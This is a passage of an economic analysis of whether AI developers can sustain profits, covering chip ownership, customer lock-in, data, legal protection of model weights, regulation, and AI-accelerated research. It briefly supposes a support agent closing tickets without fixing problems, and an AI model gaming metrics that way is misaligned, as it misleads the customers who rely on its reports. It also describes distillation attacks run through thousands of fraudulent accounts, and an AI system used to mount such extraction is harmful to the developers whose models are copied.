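Owning chips does not make Google's models themselves more profitable. Suppose a chip costs Google $2 an hour to own, and Google can earn $5 an hour by renting it out or $6 by running Gemini on it. Running Gemini makes a profit of $4 an hour, but $3 of that comes from owning the chip, because Google could make the same $3 by renting it out. Gemini adds only $1, the same as a developer with an equally good model would earn after paying $5 in rent.

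That income helps in a price war. If competition cut revenue to $4 per chip-hour, a developer paying $5 in rent would lose $1, while Google would still earn $2 more than its costs. But Google would earn more by renting the chip out for $5, and it already rents out chips on a large scale. Anthropic, one of Gemini's main rivals, has by itself committed to spend about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud, Rijo reports.

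In a chip glut, developers with short contracts have the advantage. If rents fell to $1 an hour, they could rent a chip that costs Google $2 an hour to own. Anthropic would gain much less, because its long contracts expose it to many of the same losses as an owner. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

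If Anthropic could not pay, its landlords and lenders would share the losses. One company that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Google would absorb the losses on its own chips, but it could cover them with its profits from search and advertising.

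## Customer lock-in, data, intellectual property and regulation

The fourth premise of the argument is that developers own nothing else that is scarce. A lead in quality and an old contract for cheap chips are exceptions, but both are temporary. Developers may also have customers who find it hard to leave, data that nobody else has, legal rights over their models, or government rules that keep competitors out. Any of these would protect a developer's profits only if it stopped a rival with an equally good model from selling AI work at its running cost of $2 an hour.

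### What it costs to leave

Suppose a company buys 100,000 hours of AI work a year at $5 an hour, and a rival offers the same work for $2. To switch, the company must spend $300,000 to rewrite its instructions, reconnect its databases, test the results and retrain its staff. It expects to reconsider its choice after a year, when better models will be out, so it counts only one year of savings, which is also $300,000. The current supplier can therefore keep charging $5 even though a perfect substitute sells for $2.

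A developer's hourly price can exceed its rival's by at most the switching cost divided by the hours of work over which the customer expects to recover that cost.

| Situation | Switching cost | Hours over which the customer recovers it | Possible premium per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300,000 | 100,000 | $3.00 |
| Customer expects to stay three years with the new supplier | $300,000 | 300,000 | $1.00 |
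| AI use grows tenfold, switching cost stays the same | $300,000 | 1,000,000 | $0.30 |
| AI use and switching cost both grow tenfold | $3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $3.00 |
| Software agents do most of the switching | $30,000 | 100,000 | $0.30 |

A one-time switching cost, such as rewriting instructions for a new model, protects a developer less as customers use more AI. To keep a large premium, a developer needs a product that becomes harder to leave the more a customer uses it.

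### Selling products and digital workers

Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to build such products, because customers can't swap a product as easily as the model inside it. OpenAI has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT rather than from selling other software makers access to its models. Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from model access in early 2026, but its programming product, Claude Code, was growing fast. According to Brookings, Kshirsagar also said in January that if models become a commodity, developers will need revenue from applications to justify their spending on data centers and chips.

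A product can keep customers by accumulating things they would lose by leaving, such as past conversations, uploaded documents, custom tests and workflows built around the model. Narayanan and Kapur think the strongest form of this lock-in is the *digital worker*, an agent that a company treats as a member of staff. They suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major developer. An agent that works with every team would learn much that nobody in the company has written down. A rival's agent could be just as capable but less useful at first, like a new hire. Selling digital workers would also let developers compete for what companies spend on labor, which is far more than they spend on software.

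The authors expect companies to resist this product more than any other, because it could do an employee's work and be effectively impossible to remove. Developers also lack much of the data they would need. Companies keep their customer, staff and financial records in established systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, whose owners have little reason to help a developer take over their relationships with those companies.

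Bundling is a stronger barrier, but it mostly protects companies that already sell office software. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, and Google includes Gemini in its office software. A customer who already pays for the bundle sees an extra hour of AI work as free, so even a rival's offer at cost looks expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the rivals shut out, because they have no comparable office suite.

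Habit can keep customers with one developer. Staff learn the quirks of its agents and may lose the skill of doing the work unaided. Some users become attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after they protested its removal. Buyers also can't judge the quality of some work, such as strategic advice, even after they receive it. Narayanan and Kapur compare this to the work of lawyers and consultants, whose clients rely on reputation. A rival with an equally good model could offer such work at $2 an hour and still fail to sell it, because customers couldn't confirm that it was as good.

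Once customers are locked in, a developer could charge for results, such as a fee for each complaint its agent resolves, but both sides could cheat. Customers could combine several complaints into one ticket, and the developer's agent could close tickets without fixing the problem.

Some older ways of keeping customers have not worked in AI so far. Windows became more valuable as more programs ran on it, but OpenAI's attempt at a similar marketplace, the GPT Store, did not succeed. Narayanan and Kapur consider Anthropic's plugins too thin to create a meaningful switching cost.

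### Do customers stay?

Most firms use one model for nearly everything. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But a single model accounted for more than 90% of use at most of the firms that used several. The researchers think these firms were trying out alternatives rather than relying on different models for different tasks.

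A firm's use of a single model is weak evidence of lock-in. The firm may use that model because it is the best for its work, and may leave as soon as another is better. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had accounted for only 20% of use four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. Some of that turnover came from customers upgrading to a newer model from the same developer, but the leading developer also changed, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each holding the largest share at some point in the year.

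The study may also understate how many firms buy from competing developers, because its firm-level records come from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which sold OpenAI's models but not yet Anthropic's during the period. A firm that used GPT models on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would appear to use only OpenAI's.

The consultancy paper *Contested Ground* (2025) reports that business customers deal with several providers at once, probably because they came to fear lock-in after earlier technology purchases. This is compatible with the 90% figure. A second supplier that gets 5% of the work already has a contract, a security review and a connection to the customer's systems, so the customer can quickly give it more work. The threat of doing so can hold down the first supplier's price even if the customer never carries it out.

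Some customers do switch. The investor Tunguz quotes Lindy, which sells AI assistants and moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4. Lindy said the move would save millions of dollars and had improved performance on many of its main uses. Software companies like Lindy are probably the easiest customers to lose, because they have engineers who can make the change and their margins depend on the price of tokens. A hospital or a bank would take longer to switch.

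Anthropic had secured little of its revenue in advance. Kahn reports that the company has been moving business customers into multi-year deals that they cannot cancel and that set a minimum spend, in exchange for lower token prices. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had not yet delivered, slightly less than it sold in the second quarter alone. The discounts it gives for these commitments also reduce its margin.

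Customers who buy Claude through a cloud provider may be more locked in to that provider than to Anthropic. McEachran (2026) reports in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and 48% in the first nine months of 2026, went through Amazon and Google. Both also sell other developers' models. A customer tied to Amazon's cloud can replace Claude with one of these models without changing its contract or moving its data, so the cost of leaving that cloud protects Amazon's income more than Anthropic's.

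Large customers also have bargaining power. In 2025, Anthropic's two biggest customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue. By September 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, but the five biggest still made up about a quarter. A developer that might lose 5% of its sales in one negotiation will often cut its price, even when the customer's switching costs are high.

AI developers can also be locked in to their own suppliers. PitchBook (2026) estimates that it would cost $3–5 billion for Anthropic to leave SpaceX's data centers in an emergency.

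### Standards and agents that make leaving easier

Unlike a human employee's knowledge of a company, a digital worker's is mostly stored text, which is as easy to copy as model weights. If the customer keeps that text on its own servers, a rival's agent can read it and start work with the same knowledge. But if the developer keeps it and offers no way to export it, a customer who switches developers has to begin again. The lock-in therefore comes from the contract and the product's design, and a careful buyer can negotiate both before signing.

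Open standards also make it easier for customers to switch between developers. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to databases and other software. OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A company that builds a connector to its sales records in this format can use it with models from all three developers. Anthropic gave up a possible source of lock-in, but its models could work with many more systems. Narayanan and Kapur think that if open standards keep the software that coordinates agents simple and replaceable, much of the value may go to customers and to the firms that install agents for them.

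AI agents can also do the work of switching by rewriting instructions for a new model, running the customer's tests on both models and fixing what breaks. In the example, that lowers the switching cost from $300,000 to $30,000 and the possible premium from $3 an hour to 30 cents. Business software companies kept their margins partly because installing a replacement took months of consultants' time, which is the kind of work AI developers are trying to make cheap. But agents can't easily change people's habits, and they can't test a new model where the customer has no reliable measure of good work.

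Lock-in could therefore stop a rival from selling at cost to some customers, especially those who let one developer hold their records and run their workflows. Few large customers seem to have been in that position in 2026. Anthropic's growth slowed when its models looked weaker, and open-weight models came to process most of the tokens on two routing services within months. The evidence may look quite different in a few years if developers succeed with digital workers.

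### Data that rivals can buy, and data they can't

Data affects competition earlier than lock-in does. Once a rival has an equally good model, it no longer matters whose data was better. Data is therefore a barrier only if a lack of it prevents the rival from building that model or makes doing so too expensive.

| Kind of data | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone, though some sites now block or charge AI companies |
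| Licensed archives of news, books and forums | Anyone who can pay, unless the owner sells exclusively |
| Work commissioned from experts | Anyone who can pay |
| Training environments | Anyone who can build or buy them |
| Records of how customers use a product | Only companies with many users, and only with permission |

Web text was the main ingredient of early language models, and newcomers can collect it much as incumbents did. Access to archives costs money, however. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. Specialist firms recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to write model answers or grade a model's work, and sell the resulting data to competing developers.

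A *training environment* is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a software project with a bug in it, where a model can attempt a task and a program can check the result. The model learns from the attempts that succeed. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* argues that since late 2024 such environments have mattered more for progress than the amount of human text. A developer's engineers can build these environments before it has a large customer base.

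Anything a rival can buy is a fixed cost. Fixed costs can limit the number of competitors, but they don't stop those competitors from undercutting each other. In the earlier $50 billion market, three equal developers could barely pay for training. If data added $1 billion to each developer's costs, one would have to leave, and by the same Cournot formula the price would rise from 1.43 to 1.83 times running cost. So expensive data can support a markup even though no developer owns anything unique.

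Usage records are different, because developers can't buy their competitors'. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman fear a cycle in which a popular model collects more data from its users, improves and becomes more popular still. Search engines and social networks have benefited from similar cycles. *Contested Ground* found in 2025 that the cycle seemed largely absent in generative AI. The industry's history is also evidence against such a cycle. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* points out that in 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the new design on which today's language models are based, and looked like the obvious future monopolist. Google also had years of search records, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

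Usage records may be more valuable for agents than they were for chatbots. A programming agent's records show which real tasks it failed and which of its changes an engineer rejected. Developers can turn those failures into training environments that resemble customers' work more closely than any an outsider could invent. Businesses have so far been reluctant to let developers train on such records, but Narayanan and Kapur warn that this may not last, because a developer needs only one willing customer in each industry.

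A developer that builds a better model from private data still has to sell the model's answers, and a rival can use those answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. The rival never sees the private data, but it can copy part of what the model learned from it. Private data is therefore worth more to a developer that can stop others from training on its model's output.

### Who owns a model's weights?

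Developers have three legal tools for protecting their models, and none of them reaches a rival that independently trains an equally good one.

**Copyright** would be the most powerful protection for model weights, because it binds everyone. But in the United States it covers only works with a human author, and it is unsettled whether weights qualify, because an automatic process set up by humans produces them. Meta relied on copyright in 2023 when it asked the software site GitHub to remove a program for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights, but by then copies had spread too widely for removal notices to matter.

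**Trade secret law** protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It fits closed weights well, and a company that stole them, or knowingly bought them from the thief, would break the law. But American trade secret law explicitly allows independent invention and reverse engineering. The protection can also end if the secret becomes public, so a developer whose weights leaked onto the internet might win damages from the person responsible but not regain the protection.

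Developers have to protect their model weights physically as well as legally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training on a new frontier model to better protect the weights from theft. If a model earns $1 billion a month while it leads, and the delay shortens its lead by a month, protecting the weights costs the developer $1 billion. The delay may still be worth it, because a thief with enough chips could compete from the first day while paying only to run the model.

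Developers use contracts to limit who can use the models they make available, and how. Meta's Llama license, for example, was open only to companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users, according to Korinek and Vipra. That excluded Meta's largest competitors while letting almost everyone else use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic also use contract terms against distillation.

### What ProCD v. Zeidenberg settled

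The leading American case on contracts over freely copyable data concerns one of the phone directories whose prices collapsed. ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling listings from over 3,000 phone books. It sold them cheaply to consumers under a license that forbade commercial use, and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg, a graduate student, bought the consumer version and set up a company that sold the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses.

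ProCD could not claim copyright in the listings themselves. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1991, in *Feist v. Rural*, that phone listings are facts, and that the work of collecting them does not make them anyone's property. ProCD sued over the license instead. In 1996 a federal appeals court decided two points in its favor:

- The license was a binding contract, although Zeidenberg could read it only after paying, because he could have returned the product if he objected to the terms.
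- Copyright law did not override the contract, because copyright binds everyone and a contract binds only those who agree to it. As Judge Frank Easterbrook put it, "strangers may do as they please."

ProCD v. Zeidenberg helps AI developers against their own customers. A company that accepts terms forbidding it to train a competing model, and then trains one anyway, can be liable even if nobody owns a copyright in the answers. But the terms don't bind someone who never accepted them. Judge Easterbrook noted in the case that a person who found ProCD's disc on the street would not be bound by its license. Model answers can also be obtained secondhand. The university group that built Vicuna in 2023 trained it on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

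Nor could winning protect ProCD from the price war, because its real competitors had compiled their own listings and owed it nothing.

Other courts have been less willing to enforce a contract against copying when the company suing has no copyright claim. The lyrics website Genius, which did not own the lyrics it displayed, accused Google of copying them in breach of the site's terms. In 2022 another federal appeals court ruled that copyright law overrode the contract claim. A company accused of distillation could make the same argument, and whether it succeeds may depend on where the developer sues.

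### Enforcement in 2026

Developers' terms have not prevented distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might make. Anthropic could close the accounts, but winning and collecting damages from companies in China would be much harder.

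Trade secret law might help developers in such cases. In 2020 a federal appeals court held in *Compulife v. Newman* that using software to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be trade secret theft, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue that 16 million answers reveal something secret about its model that no single answer does. The accused company would reply that learning from a product's behavior is reverse engineering, which is legal.

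A 2026 ruling shows why copyright is unlikely to protect AI models' answers from copying. Ross, a legal research startup that has since closed, trained its system on the editorial work of its competitor Westlaw. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not accept this as *fair use*, the exception that allows some unlicensed copying. Westlaw's editors are human, so their work qualifies for copyright. A model's answers generally don't, unless a person has contributed enough to count as an author. The ruling therefore helps publishers that sell text to AI developers more than it helps developers who want to protect their models' answers. Its reach is uncertain because the court stressed that this was not a case about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning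 in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

If courts do extend it, training data will get more expensive, and incumbents can afford that more easily than newcomers. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, an amount that would have bankrupted most startups.

Technical defenses seem to have done more than the law to limit distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. Applied to 16 million exchanges, that would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million. However, Anthropic is judging its own defenses, and it can measure only the harvesting it detects. A follower may also learn a good deal from a small set of well-chosen answers.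 The best open-weight model was still only about three months behind in early December, but its developer may have collected its training data before the defenses were in place, so models released during 2027 will be a better test of them.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulation can forbid a sale outright, which no contract can do. Even rules that allow sales can favor large companies by adding a fixed cost.

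The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights. The law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

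If compliance takes 30 people who cost $300,000 each, it costs $9 million a year. That is about 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate, but would have been about a fifth of Zhipu's revenue in 2024. The maximum fine can also be a larger share of a small company's revenue, because it is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €100 million, the maximum is 15% of revenue.

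The stricter duties apply to few small companies. An H100 running at about 40% of its theoretical speed would need about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $21 million at $3 an hour. A company that can pay for that, along with the experiments and staff behind it, can probably pay for compliance. The duties also fall mainly on the model's developer. Inference providers that only host open weights, which are the ones selling at close to running cost, have much less to do.

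Limits on Chinese models would matter more. Several American states and some governments elsewhere have already banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. A general ban on Chinese weights would remove the strongest open-weight models from the market and lengthen closed developers' lead from about three months to six. In the earlier example of a model that costs $5 billion to train, the longer lead would turn a $2 billion loss into a $1 billion profit. American customers would pay more because they could no longer choose the cheaper model.

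Controls on chip exports, which the United States introduced in 2022 and has changed several times since, are less direct. They leave Chinese developers with less compute for training and for serving customers, which may weaken or delay their next models. But once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, American providers can run the model on American chips and sell access to it despite the controls.

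### Rules that hold incumbents back

The largest developers are the easiest to regulate because they have offices, customers and published accounts in the countries that make the rules. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its filing that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. It also warned that the US government might restrict which China-linked customers the company can serve, and that China might limit access to American models in return. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of, so these warnings don't show how likely the risks are.

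Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US government had already blacklisted Anthropic twice, and that investors had to consider the government's willingness to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. Having a better model or loyal customers does not protect a developer from this risk.

Government vetting of new models could help or hurt incumbents, depending on which models it delays or blocks. Suppose a developer leads cheap rivals by three months and earns $1 billion a month during that lead. If only American frontier models must spend two months in review, the lead shrinks to one month and the developer loses $2 billion, unless the rivals need its released model for distillation and so are delayed too. If every model sold in the country must wait equally long, the lead is still three months. If reviewers approve closed models but reject open weights of the same ability,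 because nobody can recall a published file, cheap copies never become legally available and the developer keeps its lead over them.

Restricting the strongest models to approved customers would leave developers with fewer buyers. But rivals would learn less from each sale, because a model with a few hundred known users is much harder to distill than one that anyone can pay to query.

Governments can also require companies to make switching easier. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor, and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. Lawmakers wrote it for cloud services, and it is unclear how much of a digital worker's accumulated memory a customer could take to a competitor. Narayanan and Kapur want governments to set rules on portability and common standards before AI lock-in becomes established. They note that the American and British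 competition authorities have so far concentrated on chips, data centers and models, and have given less attention to the products where Narayanan and Kapur expect lock-in to develop.

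## When AI copies do AI research

A developer can use copies of its model to help build the next one, as well as hiring them out to customers. Because a better model is a better researcher, and the developer can run many copies of it, a small lead might grow until no rival sells a close substitute. The argument's second premise would then fail permanently, whereas an ordinary research lead lasts only until a rival's next release.

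Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the early stages of AI doing AI research. The company's agents already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though this does not mean they do eight times as much research. *Recursive self-improvement* would mean that an AI system could design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic writes that it has not reached this point and that this outcome is not inevitable.

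Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop" as the core business plan in Anthropic's share filing, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. That may explain why, as *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported, its research sped up in the same months that Amodei was urging the whole industry to slow down.

### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

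Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a follower, counting in months of progress at the old, human pace. Three things change that lead:

- *Feedback*. The leader's better model speeds up its research. Each month of lead might add 0.1 months of extra progress every month.
- *Leakage*. The follower learns from the leader's papers, former staff and products, and so makes up a share of the lead every month.
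- *Chip advantage*. If the leader can run more experiments, it gains a fixed amount of extra progress every month.

Put together,

change in lead per month = (feedback − leakage) × lead + chip advantage

| Case | Feedback | Leakage | Chip advantage | Lead after a year | Lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chips | 10% | 15% | 0 | 1.6 months | Disappears |
| Leader has more chips | 10% | 15% | 0.2 months | 3.5 months | Settles at 4 months |
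| Returns to research diminish | 5% | 15% | 0.2 months | 2.3 months | Settles at 2 months |
| AI becomes a better researcher | 20% | 15% | 0.2 months | 8.6 months | Keeps growing |
| Leader keeps more secrets | 10% | 5% | 0.2 months | 8.6 months | Keeps growing |

The leader's advantage keeps growing only if feedback is stronger than leakage. If feedback is weaker, a leader with more chips stays ahead and can charge for it, but its lead stops growing. Feedback may also weaken over time, because researchers find the easy improvements first, so a lead that grows quickly for a year can still level off.

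Faster research doesn't raise profits if every developer gets it. If the leader and the follower both work twice as fast, a three-month lead shrinks to six weeks. A model that earns $1 billion a month while it leads would then bring in $1.5 billion before the follower caught up, instead of $3 billion.

Scarce chips limit the feedback, because researchers need them to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress in software is proportional to

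labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor includes human and AI researchers, and compute means the chips that run experiments. With ten times the labor and the same chips, research goes about 3.5 times as fast. A leader with twice the follower's labor would be 46% faster, but a follower with twice the leader's chips would make up most of that difference. The formula may overstate the value of labor, because it allows enough copies to make up for any shortage of chips. Past some point, extra copies would just wait for experiments to finish.

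### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the strength of this feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

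METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers *well-specified tasks*, which have clear answers. It rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
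| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last row other than Anthropic pulling away from its competitors. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

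METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli objects that a developer whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and calculates that AI's share falls below half once those chips are counted. The split matters for a developer's lead because any rival with enough money can rent chips and get whatever part of the speed-up came from extra experiments.

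METR also found that AI working alone was not yet producing major advances in the areas that matter most for training a model, although some researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic could also redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The remaining public evidence is a benchmark trend and the judgment of people who saw more of the evidence.

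Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is the true reason, the company thinks its research methods would help rivals. In terms of the two-firm model, it is trying to keep leakage low.

### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet that threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company does not think it is close to having. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

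The policy applies if Anthropic either observes such a doubling or expects one. Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. One day before the announcement, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

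Acting on a forecast can be justified because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, and Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterward. But as Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say how large the predicted speed-up would be, when it would happen, or which models would cause it. Its redactions also kept METR from describing the company's own forecasts for future models. Anthropic made the announcement eight days before it priced its shares. Faster research could appeal to investors, although a company that misleads them in a filing faces legal penalties.

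Observers disagree about whether the doubling had already happened. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold. METR calculates that the figures in the private version of the report imply a factor of 1.97, which is too uncertain to distinguish meaningfully from 2. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

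### Fast progress and runaway leads

Narayanan and Kapur call it "highly implausible" that recursive self-improvement will let one or more developers escape ordinary competition, and leave the full argument to a longer paper. They add that many investors and policymakers must plan for the case where no developer escapes, which is sensible advice but not evidence about how likely an escape is. Their better evidence is that larger models, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all spread among the leading developers at almost the same time, which means that leakage has been high. However, they wrote before METR's assessment, and past leakage is a weaker guide if developers now do more of their research with models that nobody outside can use.

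The contrary case starts from an estimate of how much faster researchers must be working for progress to double, which Cotra (2026) derives in stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is employed by METR but did not work on the Anthropic report or see the redacted evidence.

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If total progress doubles while compute supplies the same amount as before, methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
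2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, labor must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor still, perhaps ten times as much as before.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra describes a similar speed-up as every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. If better models raise the figure further, progress compounds, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

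The second step is the weakest. If Anthropic also doubled its experiment compute, the upper figure of nine falls to 4.5. But the acceleration has already surprised careful forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, but accepts that a bottleneck could intervene.

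Both writers are arguing about how fast AI will improve, which is a separate question from how large the gap between developers will be. OpenAI and Google can also use their own models for research. If they gain as much from this as Anthropic does, AI could improve extraordinarily quickly while the three companies kept undercutting each other's prices.

In late 2026, competitors seemed to be staying close behind the leader. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed users in September, during the period when METR found Anthropic was accelerating. In early December, the best open-weight model was still about three months behind the best closed models on sale. If a leader doubles its speed and a follower stays three months behind, the follower must have doubled its speed too. But the follower is further behind in ability than before, because three months now bring as much progress as six months used to.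 So although the lag in time hadn't grown, customers who could use the extra ability may have had more reason to pay for the leader's model.

November's evidence makes strong feedback much more credible than it was in the summer, so "highly implausible" seems overstated. But a runaway lead also requires leakage to fall, and nobody has shown that it has.

### Selling the best model or keeping it

A developer that can use its own model for research can run each chip for customers or for research. In an earlier example, a chip earned $12 an hour running the leading developer's model for customers. The table compares that with the value of a chip-hour spent on research, assuming each extra month of lead is worth $1 billion. The developer moves 50 million chip-hours at a time from sales to research, and each batch adds half as much to the lead as the one before.

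| Batch moved to research | Extra lead with human researchers | Value per chip-hour | Extra lead with AI researchers | Value per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 month | $20 | 2 months | $40 |
| Second | 0.5 months | $10 | 1 month | $20 |
| Third | 0.25 months | $5 | 0.5 months | $10 |

With human researchers, the developer moves one batch of chips from serving customers to research, because a second batch would earn more serving customers. If AI doubles what each experiment achieves, the developer moves two batches. That leaves fewer chips to serve customers, who probably pay higher prices even though the model they use is no more expensive to run.

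A shortage of chips is a reason to sell less of a model, but leakage can be a reason not to sell it at all, because rivals can distill a model that is on sale or use it for their own research. Suppose selling a new model for three months brings in $3 billion but helps rivals catch up a month sooner. The developer should sell if a month of lead is worth $1 billion, but keep the model to itself if feedback has raised that value to $4 billion. Keeping the model also makes a runaway lead more likely because it reduces leakage. In the two-firm table, cutting leakage from 15% to 5% was enough to keep the lead growing.

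Most developers can't afford to stop selling. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue pays for compute, which keeps the cycle going. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover its commitments for the next year, but less than a third of those due through 2030. Without customers, it would depend on investors willing to wait years for a return. Google could go much longer without AI customers because it has profits from search and advertising.

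As a compromise, a developer can keep its best model for its own researchers and sell the second best. This costs less than selling no models, because the developer still earns an income, and rivals can distill only the weaker model.

### Are developers holding models back?

Leading developers do have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with the Mythos models. The acceleration shows clearly once the scores of internal models are included. But every developer always has unreleased models, because testing a new one takes weeks or months. A growing delay between a model's first internal use and its sale would be evidence of deliberate withholding, but developers don't publish those dates consistently.

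Limited releases are just as hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. But a developer might also limit a release because it is short of chips or worried about distillation.

Anthropic's division of its compute is more informative. By Kahn's figures, serving customers took only about a quarter of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, but each dollar spent on serving brought in nearly $7. The company was evidently willing to give most of its compute to research while sales were very profitable. Each research dollar wasn't necessarily worth $7, though, because Anthropic might have had to cut prices to sell much more AI work.

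Nathan Lambert goes further and predicts that developers will let their token-selling businesses decay. That should lead to slower releases, stricter usage limits and little interest in matching rivals' prices. But in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still behaved as if they wanted customers who buy tokens. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, at less than half the price, and OpenAI cut its price for comparable ability by 80% within a month.

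The prediction could still come true if research becomes valuable enough. Developers would then earn less from selling tokens because they had moved chips to more valuable research, so the decline would not prove that price competition had caused it.

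## How profits affect spending on safety

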